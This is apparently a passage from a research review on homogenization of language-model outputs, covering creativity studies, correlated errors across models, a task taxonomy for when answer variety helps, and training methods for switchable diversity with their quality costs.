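A model's narrow output matters more if it carries over into what people write. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser ran an online experiment in which some short-story writers received ideas from a language model. Readers rated their stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the gains were largest for the less creative writers. But these stories were also more alike than those by people working alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer gains from using the model while readers as a group get a narrower range of stories. Slocum and colleagues also cite Padmakumar and He's *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content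 Diversity?* (2024) as evidence that the loss of diversity extends to people who use these models.

This is early evidence, and any shared source of ideas, not just a language model, would probably make stories more alike. The result also may not apply to every way of using a model. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind*, a later review, argues that the outcome depends on the writer's expertise, the prompts, the task and how heavily the writer relies on the model's suggestions.

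Using different models may not keep people's work varied, because different models often give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, and reported 25 models in detail. On an embedding scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity within a single model was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

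These similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing what varied answers would score. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, far below 0.8, but they present that figure only as a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the method used to identify different ideas, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8.

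Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from a shared topic, format and tone. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities between models as low as 0.71, which is about what two different ideas would score, so the low end of their range is weak evidence of convergence. More of the effect remains within single models, where pairs of answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas did.

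Counting ideas shows the repetition more clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the images in 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 of the models in the original study. A river appeared in 90% of them, and in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so these figures overstate the general problem. No one knows how many people would choose a river, an image that goes back to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample of human answers to find out, but did not use these answers as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

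### Shared errors

Repeated mistakes can do more direct harm than repeated metaphors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and designs. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

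Random choice is a weak baseline, because good multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong answers that also fool people. But the cause of shared errors matters little to someone relying on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade others overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it makes the same mistake.

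Voting also helps less when models make the same mistakes. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right on more than 99% of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, a vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper treats as knowledge that voting fails to recover. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because 15 random guesses at a question with four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

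Shared judgements matter most when several institutions decide about the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés, in which each firm used the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms shared a single ranking, 75% would get none, so using different models helped a great deal but did not solve the problem.

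Careful human readers might also have rejected some of the excluded applicants as unsuitable. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which shared rankings help applicants on average, because those who get offers have more choice of where to work. The people harmed are those the models misjudge, because the next firm is likely to repeat the error.

Copies of one model are an extreme case of this. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, notes that the choices of a model's copies are correlated, so one mistake can repeat across all of them. If each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous errors, three independent reviewers would all miss the same error one time in 1,000, but three copies that always agree would miss it one time in ten.

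### Uniformity as a safety problem

Correlated failure is the most concrete reason to treat uniformity as a safety issue. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, gives a broader reason and argues that AI safety research should make homogenization a central concern. The argument starts with people who appear rarely or inaccurately in training data. A model that favours common patterns makes them even rarer in its output. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. When the prompt left the gender open, the nurse was by default a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when a story began with a nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes twisted the plot to make the nurse a woman.

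Rios-Sialer argues that everyone else loses too. New ideas often come from the margins of a society, and rare cases can matter more than common ones. For example, a self-driving car's safety can depend on how it handles an unusual situation on the road. Over time, people who read a narrow range of stories and explanations may find it harder to imagine alternatives, and so lose influence over their own culture. Rios-Sialer counts this as an existential risk of AI. Another is that today's harms could escalate, as happened when recommendation algorithms on social networks contributed to polarisation and, in some places, violence.

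These long-term claims are much less certain than the claim about correlated errors. The experiment with nurses measured what a model writes but didn't test how its stories affect readers. The comparison with social networks also fits poorly, because an echo chamber narrows what each group reads and drives the groups apart. A model that told everyone the same thing would be more likely to make the groups agree, perhaps on something false.

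Rios-Sialer accepts that developers narrow a model's behaviour partly to suppress dangerous tendencies learned from its training data, but thinks too little research has examined how to do this without narrowing everything else. Murthy and colleagues similarly suggest that aligning a model with human values may compromise "other notions of safety", including diversity of thought. If they are right, developers can't count every loss of variety as a gain in safety. To weigh the lost variety against the dangers suppressed, developers would need an estimate of how much harm uniformity does, which neither paper provides.

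### One random view or several

Much of this case assumes that variety means giving different people different answers, which is a poor way to tell anyone about a disagreement. A model that answered the question about income inequality in proportion to the survey would recommend a higher minimum wage to 55% of users and lower taxes on the wealthy to 10%. Although users as a group would hear all four views, each would see only one, chosen by chance, with no sign that many people disagree. A single answer that explained all four views and how common each was would serve every user better. Lake, Choi and Durrett found that a chat model often combined views in this way.

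This objection rules out random sampling as a remedy for contested questions, but the training problem remains. Slocum and colleagues' formula applies to any pair of answers, including two summaries of a debate. If 60% of raters prefer the summary that omits the least popular view, the trained model will omit that view 98% of the time, so protecting minority views means checking what the summaries contain.

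The argument about simulated people still holds, because a survey researcher wants one view from each simulated respondent rather than a balanced summary. However, random sampling alone won't produce believable respondents. Someone who associates "obligation" with grey should usually give the same answer when asked again, and independent draws from one distribution don't provide that consistency.

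The case for giving different people different answers is strongest in creative work, because writers who all see the same suggestions will choose among the same few. Offering several ideas at once still helps. Of the 750 metaphor replies that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from newer models, 132 offered several metaphors, and most of those came from five of the 15 models. Counting every metaphor offered, the replies had as much variety as about 6.2 equally common images. The 617 replies that gave a single metaphor had the variety of only 1.9. Of the 37 images the models used, 26 appeared only in replies that offered several.

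A longer list of suggestions gives a writer more choice, and giving different writers different lists keeps their work from converging. Verbalized sampling gives writers more choice only if the software shows them all the candidate responses.

The objection doesn't defeat the argument from shared errors either. If one firm misjudges an applicant, the applicant needs the next firm to judge independently, and a more balanced report at the first firm can't provide that. But drawing more varied answers from a single model adds little independence. If the model has learned something false, most of its samples will repeat it. If it is unsure, sampling spreads the wrong answers across different users without making them rarer. Even models from different companies share many errors, and Kim and colleagues call the use of several models "not a panacea". The Colombian benchmark results suggest improving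 individual models and grounding answers in the legal sources, rather than relying on consensus.

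## The view that it depends on the task, and where variety matters most

People who favour uniform answers cite tasks such as refund rules and drug doses, while those who favour variety cite stories, surveys and job applications. Both may be right, since each side has picked the tasks that suit it. In *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can tell whether a model's answers are too uniform without knowing what the user asked for. A model that answers every request for a joke with a knock-knock joke would be more useful if it varied them, but nobody wants several answers to a sum. They also claim that a model can vary its answers more for some requests and leave the others alone, which experiments can test.

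### Eight kinds of request

Jain and colleagues, who worked at Meta and MIT, sort requests into eight categories. Each category has its own version of functional diversity.

| Category | Example | What should stay fixed | What may vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | The answer | Only the wording |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Correctness | Which correct answer the model gives |
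| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die. | The options and their odds | The outcome of each roll |
| Problem with one solution | How many whole-number divisors does 196 have? | The final answer | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a room that uses little energy but stays comfortable. | The requirements | The design |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Facts with credible sources | Which facts the answer stresses |
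| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | The form the user asked for | Theme, tone, genre, structure |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Relevance to the user's situation | The viewpoint |

Different methods can reach the same answer to a maths problem. If the question is how many divisors 196 has, one reply might list all nine. Another might factor 196 into 2² × 7² and multiply (2 + 1) by (2 + 1), which also gives nine. A student who gets lost in the first reply may follow the second, and the agreement between the two is some evidence that neither contains a mistake.

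A task with several correct answers is easy to confuse with one that requires a random choice. A request to name one Spanish-speaking country doesn't specify how often each country should come up, so a model that mostly picks Mexico may be acceptable. A simulated die roll should have six equally likely outcomes, so a model that usually rolls a four is wrong, even though four is a valid roll.

Encyclopedia questions are the riskiest of the open categories. Answers about Newton can emphasize either gravity or calculus, but they must not invent discoveries. Jain and colleagues warn that a model applying the wrong kind of variety could misrepresent historical events to make its answers differ.

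### Testing task-specific instructions

The experiment used 300 requests from five public datasets, including 50 trivia questions from SimpleQA and 50 competition problems from MATH-500. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave five answers to every request, under seven conditions. Three conditions repeated the request at a low, medium or high temperature. Two asked for variety in general terms, either by requesting five different responses at once or by repeatedly asking for "a different response". The last two did the same but explained what "different" meant for that category of request. For a maths problem, the prompt stated that there was one correct answer and that each solution should use a different strategy. For a single-answer question, it told the model to keep the answer the same.

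The same three models then judged every pair of answers, deciding whether someone who had read one would find the other redundant. Jain and colleagues grouped the equivalent answers and counted the groups, so a score of 5 means that all five answers differed and a score of 1 that they all amounted to the same thing. These are the averages for GPT-4o, with the two middle columns at the medium temperature and both requests for variety in their five-at-once form:

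| Category | Plain request, repeated | "Five different responses" | Task-specific instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Several correct answers | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Random choice | 3.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Problem with one solution | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Encyclopedia question | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Creative writing | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Advice or opinion | 1.1 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

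As the third view predicts, specific instructions reduced variety on single-answer questions and increased it in maths methods, stories and advice, all with the same model and no extra training.

Jain and colleagues say that general requests for variety produced about two distinct answers to single-answer questions, but this holds only for GPT-4o. Claude gave 1.3 to 1.6 and Gemini gave 1.1 to 1.2. GPT-4o also gave 2.0 distinct answers when it was simply asked the same question five times, so the request for variety added little or nothing. The difficulty of the questions is a likelier cause. Fifty of the 71 questions in this category came from SimpleQA, whose creators chose questions that leading models often got wrong, so GPT-4o's varying answers were probably guesses.

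If so, the instruction to keep the answer the same made the guesses agree without making them much more accurate. GPT-4o got 42% of the SimpleQA questions right with the task-specific list and 37% with plain repetition, a gap smaller than the standard error of either figure. On more than half of the questions, it must usually have repeated one wrong answer five times, and a user might take that agreement as confirmation.

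On maths, models gave 1.6 to 2.7 methods with task-specific instructions, depending on the model and the way of asking, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 with general requests. Jain and colleagues suspect that the problems were too hard for the models to find more. Their cap of 1,024 tokens per reply may also have limited the number, since a model that listed five solutions in one reply had about 200 tokens for each.

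The perfect scores on random choices are less impressive than they look. Five rolls of a fair die are all different only 9% of the time, and on average they show 3.6 distinct numbers. For a die, GPT-4o's score of 3.1 from plain repetition is closer to that average than 5.0 is. Some of the 11 requests in this category had many more options, such as picking a number from 1 to 100, and for those a score near 5 is right. A model scores higher by covering more options, but a count of distinct answers doesn't measure whether each option comes up as often as it should.

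### Did variety cost quality?

Jain and colleagues measured quality with a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and with a checklist. For the checklist, a judge model wrote three to five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer to each request should contain, then used them to grade each answer from 1 to 5. The trade-off between quality and diversity was large when they plotted reward scores against variety of vocabulary, but negligible when they plotted checklist scores against functional diversity. They concluded that earlier studies may have found a trade-off because they measured both quality and diversity badly.

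Checklist scores did fall, however, compared with an ordinary request. Weighted by the number of requests and excluding single-answer questions, GPT-4o's average was 4.6 when the request was simply repeated, 4.1 with a general request for five different responses and 4.0 with task-specific instructions. The drop from 4.6 to 4.0 is from between "very good" and "good" to "good". Claude's average fell from 4.5 with repetition to 4.2 with task-specific instructions, and Gemini's hardly changed. Jain and colleagues stress the comparison with other ways of asking for variety, in which task-specific instructions lowered scores only a little, but asking for variety at all did lower them.

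Scores fell most on encyclopedia questions for all three models, with GPT-4o's dropping from 4.7 to 3.6. This would make sense if each answer to a question about Newton's fame covered only one side of his work, because the checklist for that question includes the main points. The limit of 1,024 tokens for all five answers would have made the problem worse.

The study also changed both measures at once, replacing the reward model with checklists and vocabulary diversity with functional diversity, so it doesn't show which change made the trade-off shrink. A reward model may be inherently biased against unusual answers, in which case the checklist is the fairer test. But the checklists came from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which also wrote the answers.

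The same overlap affects the judgements of diversity. To check them, two members of the team labelled 225 pairs of answers by hand. They agreed with the combined model judges about 79% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (80%). The three models agreed with each other more often, on 89% to 94% of pairs. That could mean they apply the definition more consistently, or that they make the same mistakes.

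The test has two gaps that matter for anyone who wants to use the taxonomy. Jain and colleagues found no dataset of open-ended design problems, so they did not test that category. They also told the models the category of each request instead of asking them to work it out, so the experiment shows only how models respond when the category is already known.

### Where variety matters most

The reasoning of Jain and colleagues and of Dhingra supports ranking the uses of language models by how much variety they need, though neither gives such a ranking. A use's place in it depends mainly on whether a second, different answer would also be good, and on what happens to the bad answers that variety brings.

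Variety matters most when a model simulates a population, because the purpose is to reproduce how people differ. A researcher who has a model play 1,000 survey respondents and gets the same reply 1,000 times learns nothing about those differences. The simulation should also match the real spread of answers. If 70% of real people would say yes, an even split between yes and no is too varied.

Variety matters almost as much in synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another. In a controlled test, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026, *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*) fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 short stories, each set covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on more varied sets wrote more varied stories. A developer who trains on narrow synthetic text can therefore expect a model with narrow output, and any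 training data that model writes will probably be narrow too. Odd examples do less harm, because a filter can remove them before training.

In idea generation, people also discard the bad answers and keep the good ones. If each idea has a 5% chance of being useful, ten different ideas give about a 40% chance of at least one useful one, while ten versions of the same idea still give only 5%.

Creative writing ranks a little lower. A reader who wants one bedtime story may be happy with the most typical one, and sameness mostly harms readers as a group. Contested opinion ranks last among the uses that benefit from variety, because a single answer can set out several views. As the income-inequality example showed, that usually serves the reader better than one view drawn at random. Dhingra adds that, within one conversation, users also expect a model to stay consistent with what they have already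 told it.

When a question has a single factual answer, only the wording should vary. An unusual answer to a question about a date is almost always wrong, though the user can often look the date up. Answers about dosages should vary even less, because a wrong dose can injure someone and the patient who asked may have no way to recognise it.

Variety is least appropriate in deciding whether to refuse dangerous requests. A person who wants instructions for a weapon can keep trying and needs only one lapse. If a model complies 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. Variety helps with brainstorming for the same reason, since the user can keep the rare output they want and ignore the rest, but here that output is harmful. The wording of the refusal, or the safer help offered instead, can still vary.

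### One request with fixed and variable parts

Many requests belong at both ends of this order. Dhingra's example is a user who asks, "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" On Dhingra's account, every answer must be accurate and safe, so it must agree with verified medical facts, including how drugs interact, and leave out dangerous doses and harmful advice. To be useful, it should also offer a range of treatments, such as medicines and therapy.

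Applying this view means deciding which parts of an answer can vary. In advice about pain, the maximum dose of a painkiller, the medicines that must not be taken with it and the symptoms that need urgent care should be the same in every answer. The choice of treatments to discuss, their order and the examples can change. The tone can change too, because some patients want a plan and others first want to hear that their pain is real.

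A model that repeats medical facts consistently should still adapt its advice to each patient. A dose that is safe for one person may be dangerous for another who is older or takes other medicines, so the answer should change with the patient's circumstances but not between samples for the same patient. Dhingra makes a related point about fairness, citing work in which leaving out age and race avoided stereotypes but made diagnoses less accurate.

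The other complication is where the variety should go. As with contested opinions, each reply should cover the whole range of treatments, so that no patient hears of only one by chance.

Jain and colleagues' taxonomy works badly for this request because it gives each request a single label. The label would probably be "advice or opinion", and the instruction for that category is to give responses that each express a different viewpoint, with nothing about keeping doses fixed. The instruction for encyclopedia questions at least requires credible references. A medical assistant would need to control variety separately in different parts of an answer, perhaps by varying the list of options and then filling in the doses from a reference text.

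### Switching variety on and off

The easiest way to confine variety to certain tasks is to ask for it in the prompt, which anyone can do, but this may not restore all of it. Springer and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 72 billion parameters. The variety of the stories increased with model size in the base versions but mostly decreased with size in the post-trained ones. Asking for several stories at once helped, but the post-trained models' stories were still much less varied than those of their base versions. Several teams have therefore tried to train models that can produce more variety and have some way to turn it on or off.

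#### Annotations

Springer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, separate the choice of what to write about from the writing. If $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer and $z$ a short plan of its content, the probability of an answer is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $R$ gives the chance of choosing each plan, and $Q$ gives the chance of each text once the plan is set. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both. It teaches the model to write good answers, which is the aim, but also to prefer whatever topics happen to fill the fine-tuning data. Their method, annotation-anchored training, tries to change only $Q$:

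1. Before pretraining, another model adds tags to each chunk of text, recording such things as its topic, location and characters. The new model learns to predict the tags and then the text that follows.
2. In fine-tuning, each example consists of a request, the tags for its answer and the answer. The training signal ignores the tags, so the model learns how to write from a plan but doesn't learn new preferences about plans.
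3. In use, the model draws a set of tags and then writes to fit them. The software hides the tags from the user.

In one sample, the model drew the tags for Baghdad and a character named Mir Hussein, then began a fairy tale that includes him. The ordinary model's tale was about a girl named Alice with a heart as vast as the ocean.

Springer and colleagues measured the variety of the stories by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its choices of setting, genre and so on more evenly. For their largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, the base version scored 8.56, the ordinary fine-tuned version 6.88 and the annotated version 8.30. The method closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model at that size, 73% for the smallest model and 56% for the middle one. Average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning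 at every size.

They then had the same models answer without first choosing tags. The 2.5-billion-parameter model's score fell to 7.01, close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. They ran this test to show that the tags caused the variety, but it also shows that leaving out the tags turns the variety off. Their advice on choosing tags is similar in logic to the eight categories: tags should describe choices that the request leaves open. In mathematics, for example, they might name a proof strategy but never the final answer.

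A developer would have to pretrain a model from scratch to get most of the method's benefit. When the team added the tags only during fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method. The models were tiny by current standards and had no preference training or reinforcement learning, either of which might narrow the choice of plans again.

#### Numbered roles

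*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces a method called MoDA, which needs only a further round of reinforcement learning on an existing assistant. During training, the model answers each request six times, each time with a system prompt that assigns it a numbered role, such as role 3. The numbers have no meaning at first. The reward for answer $i$ is

$$r_i = \lambda_q\, q_i + \lambda_d\, g_i\, \min_{j \neq i} \frac{1 - \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j}{2} + \text{penalties}$$

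The term $q_i$ is a quality reward based on a reward model's score, and the two $\lambda$ coefficients set the weights of quality and variety. The fraction is the distance between this answer's embedding and that of the most similar of the other five answers, so two roles that give the same answer get no reward for variety. The gate $g_i$ is 1 if the answer reaches a quality threshold and 0 otherwise. The penalties discourage tricks such as switching language or padding the text.

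The threshold comes from the scores of five answers that the original model gave to the same request. It equals the lowest score plus a fraction of the distance between the average and the highest. If the scores lie evenly around their average, the threshold is below that average, so the gate keeps out poor answers but lets through some that are worse than the original model's typical ones. The gate still matters a great deal, because a version trained for variety alone gave the most diverse answers but its accuracy collapsed when the roles were on.

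A developer sends the request under several role numbers to get variety, or leaves the role out to get the standard behaviour. In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", the method produced 40 different shades, compared with 18 from Qwen3-8B, the model it started from. On open-ended requests that the model had not seen in training, the embedding-based diversity score rose from 0.132 to 0.482. On one idea-generation task, proposing future research papers, the score rose only from 0.155 to 0.176.

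*Forty Shades of Blue* describes the mode without numbered roles as a return to standard behaviour, but the training changes the model's weights, and performance changed even in this mode. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. HellaSwag and TruthfulQA account for most of that rise, and the original model scored so low on TruthfulQA (22.2%) that the training may partly have fixed the way it answers multiple-choice questions. In the version that reasons before it answers, the average rose by one point, but accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 90.3% to 83.9%.

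#### Noise

*PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses random noise that users don't see as the switch for variety. The method first collects many good answers to each request from several teacher models and chooses a subset that covers as many different features as possible. For stories, the features are clusters of similar meaning. It then fine-tunes a model on these answers while adding small random numbers to the embeddings of special tokens, the markers that structure a prompt, and leaving the user's words unchanged. Because each request appears with several answers and with fresh noise each time, the model can learn to use the noise to select an answer.

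On story prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning gave a diversity score of 30.9 and a quality score of 43.7 out of 100. PRISM scored 41.4 and 51.0 with its noise on, and 37.7 and 45.4 with it off. About two-thirds of the added diversity therefore stayed in the weights, and a test on Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly the same proportion. Turning off the noise is a poor way to remove the added diversity, because it removes only a third of it and also loses much of the improvement in quality.

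#### Examples in the prompt

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) aims for finer control than turning diversity on or off. It studies in-context steerability, or how well a model adjusts its probabilities to fit the examples and instructions in a prompt. For example, a user might show the model several answers from a particular group of people and ask for the next one. Base models are good at this, and post-trained assistants are worse. The paper fine-tunes base models on a collection of tasks called Spectrum Suite, then tests them on tasks from other sources.

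In 15 comparisons on multiple-choice tasks, the tuned models predicted answers better than their base models 14 times and tied once. On free-text tasks, they matched the base models in 28 of 33 comparisons, did better in four and worse in one. They also had the best calibration in nine of 15 cases. Calibration is the agreement between the probability a model gives an answer and how often that answer is correct or occurs. For simulated populations, this is more useful than a high diversity score, because a calibrated model can give varied answers where people disagree and uniform ones where they agree. However, the tuned models rely on the user to supply examples or a description of the spread they want. A survey researcher may have this information, but someone asking for a joke won't have it.

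### When a request gets the wrong label

These controls can confine variety to some degree, but none of the studies let a system decide when to use them over a stream of mixed requests. Such a system would sometimes label a request wrongly. If it mistakes a request for a joke for a factual question, the user gets the usual joke, which is what most assistants give already. The opposite mistake is worse. For questions with several correct answers, Jain and colleagues instruct the model to give a different correct answer each time. If the model follows that instruction on a question with only one correct answer and gives five different answers, at least four are wrong. A program that then picked one at random would mislead the user at least 80% of the time, even if the model could have answered correctly.

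A developer can allow for this by requiring more certainty before turning variety on. Suppose variety benefits the user by $G$ when the request is open and harms them by $L$ when it isn't. Turning it on helps on average only if the probability that the request is open exceeds $L/(L+G)$. If a wrong fact does nine times as much harm as a fresh joke does good, the classifier must assign a probability above 90%.

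How often classifiers would err is unknown, but the experiment by Jain and colleagues gives some indication. They took the majority vote of three models as the correct category. All three agreed on 79% of requests, and two of them on another 19%, so a single model would have differed from the final category on roughly 6% to 8% of requests. The majority vote wasn't always a good guide either, as it put 13 of the 50 competition maths problems in the single-answer category. The instruction for that category lets only the wording vary, so the models weren't encouraged to try another method on those problems.

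Some questions have no single right label. The taxonomy's own example of a single-answer question asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country, which is Argentina by area and Mexico by population. Another example, from Dhingra, asks who was president of the United States in 2025, which was Joe Biden until January 20 and Donald Trump afterwards. For questions like these, giving both answers is safer than any setting of the switch, because the response is complete whichever reading the user had in mind.

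A more serious gap is that none of the eight categories covers requests a model should refuse. A request for a story in which a chemist explains how to make a poison looks like creative writing. A classifier that relied only on the form of the request would turn variety on and instruct the model to change the tone, plot and point of view with each attempt. The user would then get several different answers to a request that should get the same refusal every time. *Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges that its method could produce more varied but misleading or unsafe answers, and suggests combining the diverse mode with safeguards designed for the field.

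## What variety costs in answer quality

A novelist can use ten different plot ideas from a model, but not if each is worse than the one it would have given anyway. Jain and colleagues saw average checklist scores fall when they asked models for variety. How much worse creative answers get depends on the model and the wording of the request, and the measured loss also depends on who does the grading.

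### Stories and poems

Zhang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade the stories and poems from their creative-writing tests against a published rubric. These are the averages across models:

| Way of asking | Story diversity | Story quality | Poem diversity | Poem quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 22.2 | 59.3 | 11.4 | 61.9 |
| Direct request, reasoning first | 23.2 | 58.7 | 12.2 | 63.4 |
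| Plain list | 29.6 | 56.9 | 18.3 | 61.2 |
| One at a time, in one conversation | 26.0 | 60.3 | 14.9 | 63.0 |
| Verbalized sampling | 34.7 | 56.5 | 21.9 | 61.0 |
| Verbalized sampling, reasoning first | 38.2 | 57.4 | 25.8 | 64.7 |
| Verbalized sampling over several turns | 36.0 | 59.0 | 23.2 | 66.4 |

The basic form of verbalized sampling raised story diversity by more than half and lowered quality by 2.8 points. For scale, GPT-4.1's stories scored 9.6 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini's when both models were asked directly for a story. Asking for a list of stories without probabilities lowered quality by 2.4 points, so most of the loss seems to come from writing several stories in one reply.

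Some models lost much more than the average. GPT-4.1-mini's stories fell from 50.1 to 43.4 and GPT-4.1's from 59.7 to 54.5. The poem scores vary even more between models:

| Model | Direct request | Verbalized sampling | Reasoning first | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61.1 | 56.5 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.6 | 63.7 | 60.5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.4 | 51.6 | 62.0 | 56.7 |
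| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 | 65.0 | 73.4 | 74.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.6 | 69.7 | 70.1 | 71.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 61.4 | 61.1 | 67.4 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 69.6 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.7 | 41.5 | 41.8 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 79.5 | 79.5 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also judged the poems, gained the most from the basic method. Excluding its own poems raises the average loss from 0.9 points to 2.1. The o3 row may contain a copying error, because its scores for the basic and reasoning-first versions exactly match those for direct requests with and without reasoning, including the spread around each average.

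Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to the burden of a complicated prompt. In a single reply, the model has to write five different texts, estimate a probability for each and follow a format. A stronger model should handle this more easily, and in their comparison, a pair of small models lost 4.3 points on poems while a pair of large models lost 2.7.

That difference comes entirely from the Gemini models. GPT-4.1 lost less than GPT-4.1-mini on stories but slightly more on poems, so a stronger model does not guarantee a smaller loss on poems. Llama 3.1 70B, whose direct poems had the lowest score, had the largest loss on poems, at 7.2 points.

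The two more elaborate versions of verbalized sampling mostly did better. When the model reasons first, it can settle on five ideas before writing any of them. Part of the improvement comes from reasoning itself, since reasoning also raised the quality of single poems. When the model reasons both with and without verbalized sampling, verbalized sampling adds 1.3 points to poems and takes 1.3 points off stories. Zhang and colleagues say the elaborate versions improve quality in larger models, but the reasoning version did not do so consistently. On poems, the two small models gained an average of about 1.6 points with it, while the two large ones lost an average of about 0.1, because GPT-4.1 dropped by 8.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose by almost as much.

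Asking over several turns did better. It lowered story quality by only 0.3 points and raised poem quality by 4.5, but it probably takes more computation because the model has to process the earlier candidates again at every turn.

Human raters judged only diversity, not quality, so the paper's headline gain of 25.7% in human evaluation is a gain in diversity.

### Longer lists and weaker answers

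Writing several answers in one reply does more damage as the list grows. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, collected 50 answers per question from each of 18 open models. Their questions came from real chatbot conversations, and they used three prompts, which asked for one answer per reply, two answers, or every answer the model could think of. A reward model scored each answer from 1 to 10. With a model picked at random for each question, the results were:

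| Answers requested per reply | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| One | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| Two | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| All | 27.8 | 3.7 |

In long lists, later answers scored worse than earlier ones. On a second set of questions, answers in long lists were also about two-thirds shorter than answers given on their own, so some of the drop may come from less detailed answers or from a reward model that scores longer answers higher. Zhang and colleagues noticed the same decline, so they ask for only a few candidates per call.

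Whether a long list is worth the drop in average quality depends on how the answers are used. Someone who picks the best of 50 product names may not care about the drop, but someone who receives one name drawn at random from the list will. Liu and colleagues recommend asking for one answer at a time when the quality of each answer matters more than variety.

Their main measure, diversity coverage, suits the person who skims. It is the sum of the quality scores of all the distinct answers, divided by the highest possible sum, so many mediocre answers can outweigh fewer good ones. OLMo 2 1B, a tiny model, scored 23.8% with 42.6 distinct answers of average quality 3.0, while GPT-5.4 scored 21.1% with 27.0 of average quality 4.7. A writer who reads only five suggestions would very likely prefer GPT-5.4.

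By this measure, verbalized sampling did no better than a plain request for all possible answers. After 50 answers, with 200 ideal answers as the maximum, GPT-4o covered 11.0% with the plain request and 8.7% when also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B covered 10.0% and 9.2%, respectively. When the instructions were in the system prompt, where Zhang and colleagues put theirs, asking for probabilities made almost no difference to either model's coverage. Liu and colleagues left the method out of their main experiments for this reason.

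The two teams tested different things, which may explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues asked for five candidates at a time and measured how much the texts differed in meaning, while Liu and colleagues asked for everything at once and counted distinct answers, weighted by quality. The probabilities may help most when the list is short. For someone who wants a lot of ideas, the plain request is easier and seems to work as well.

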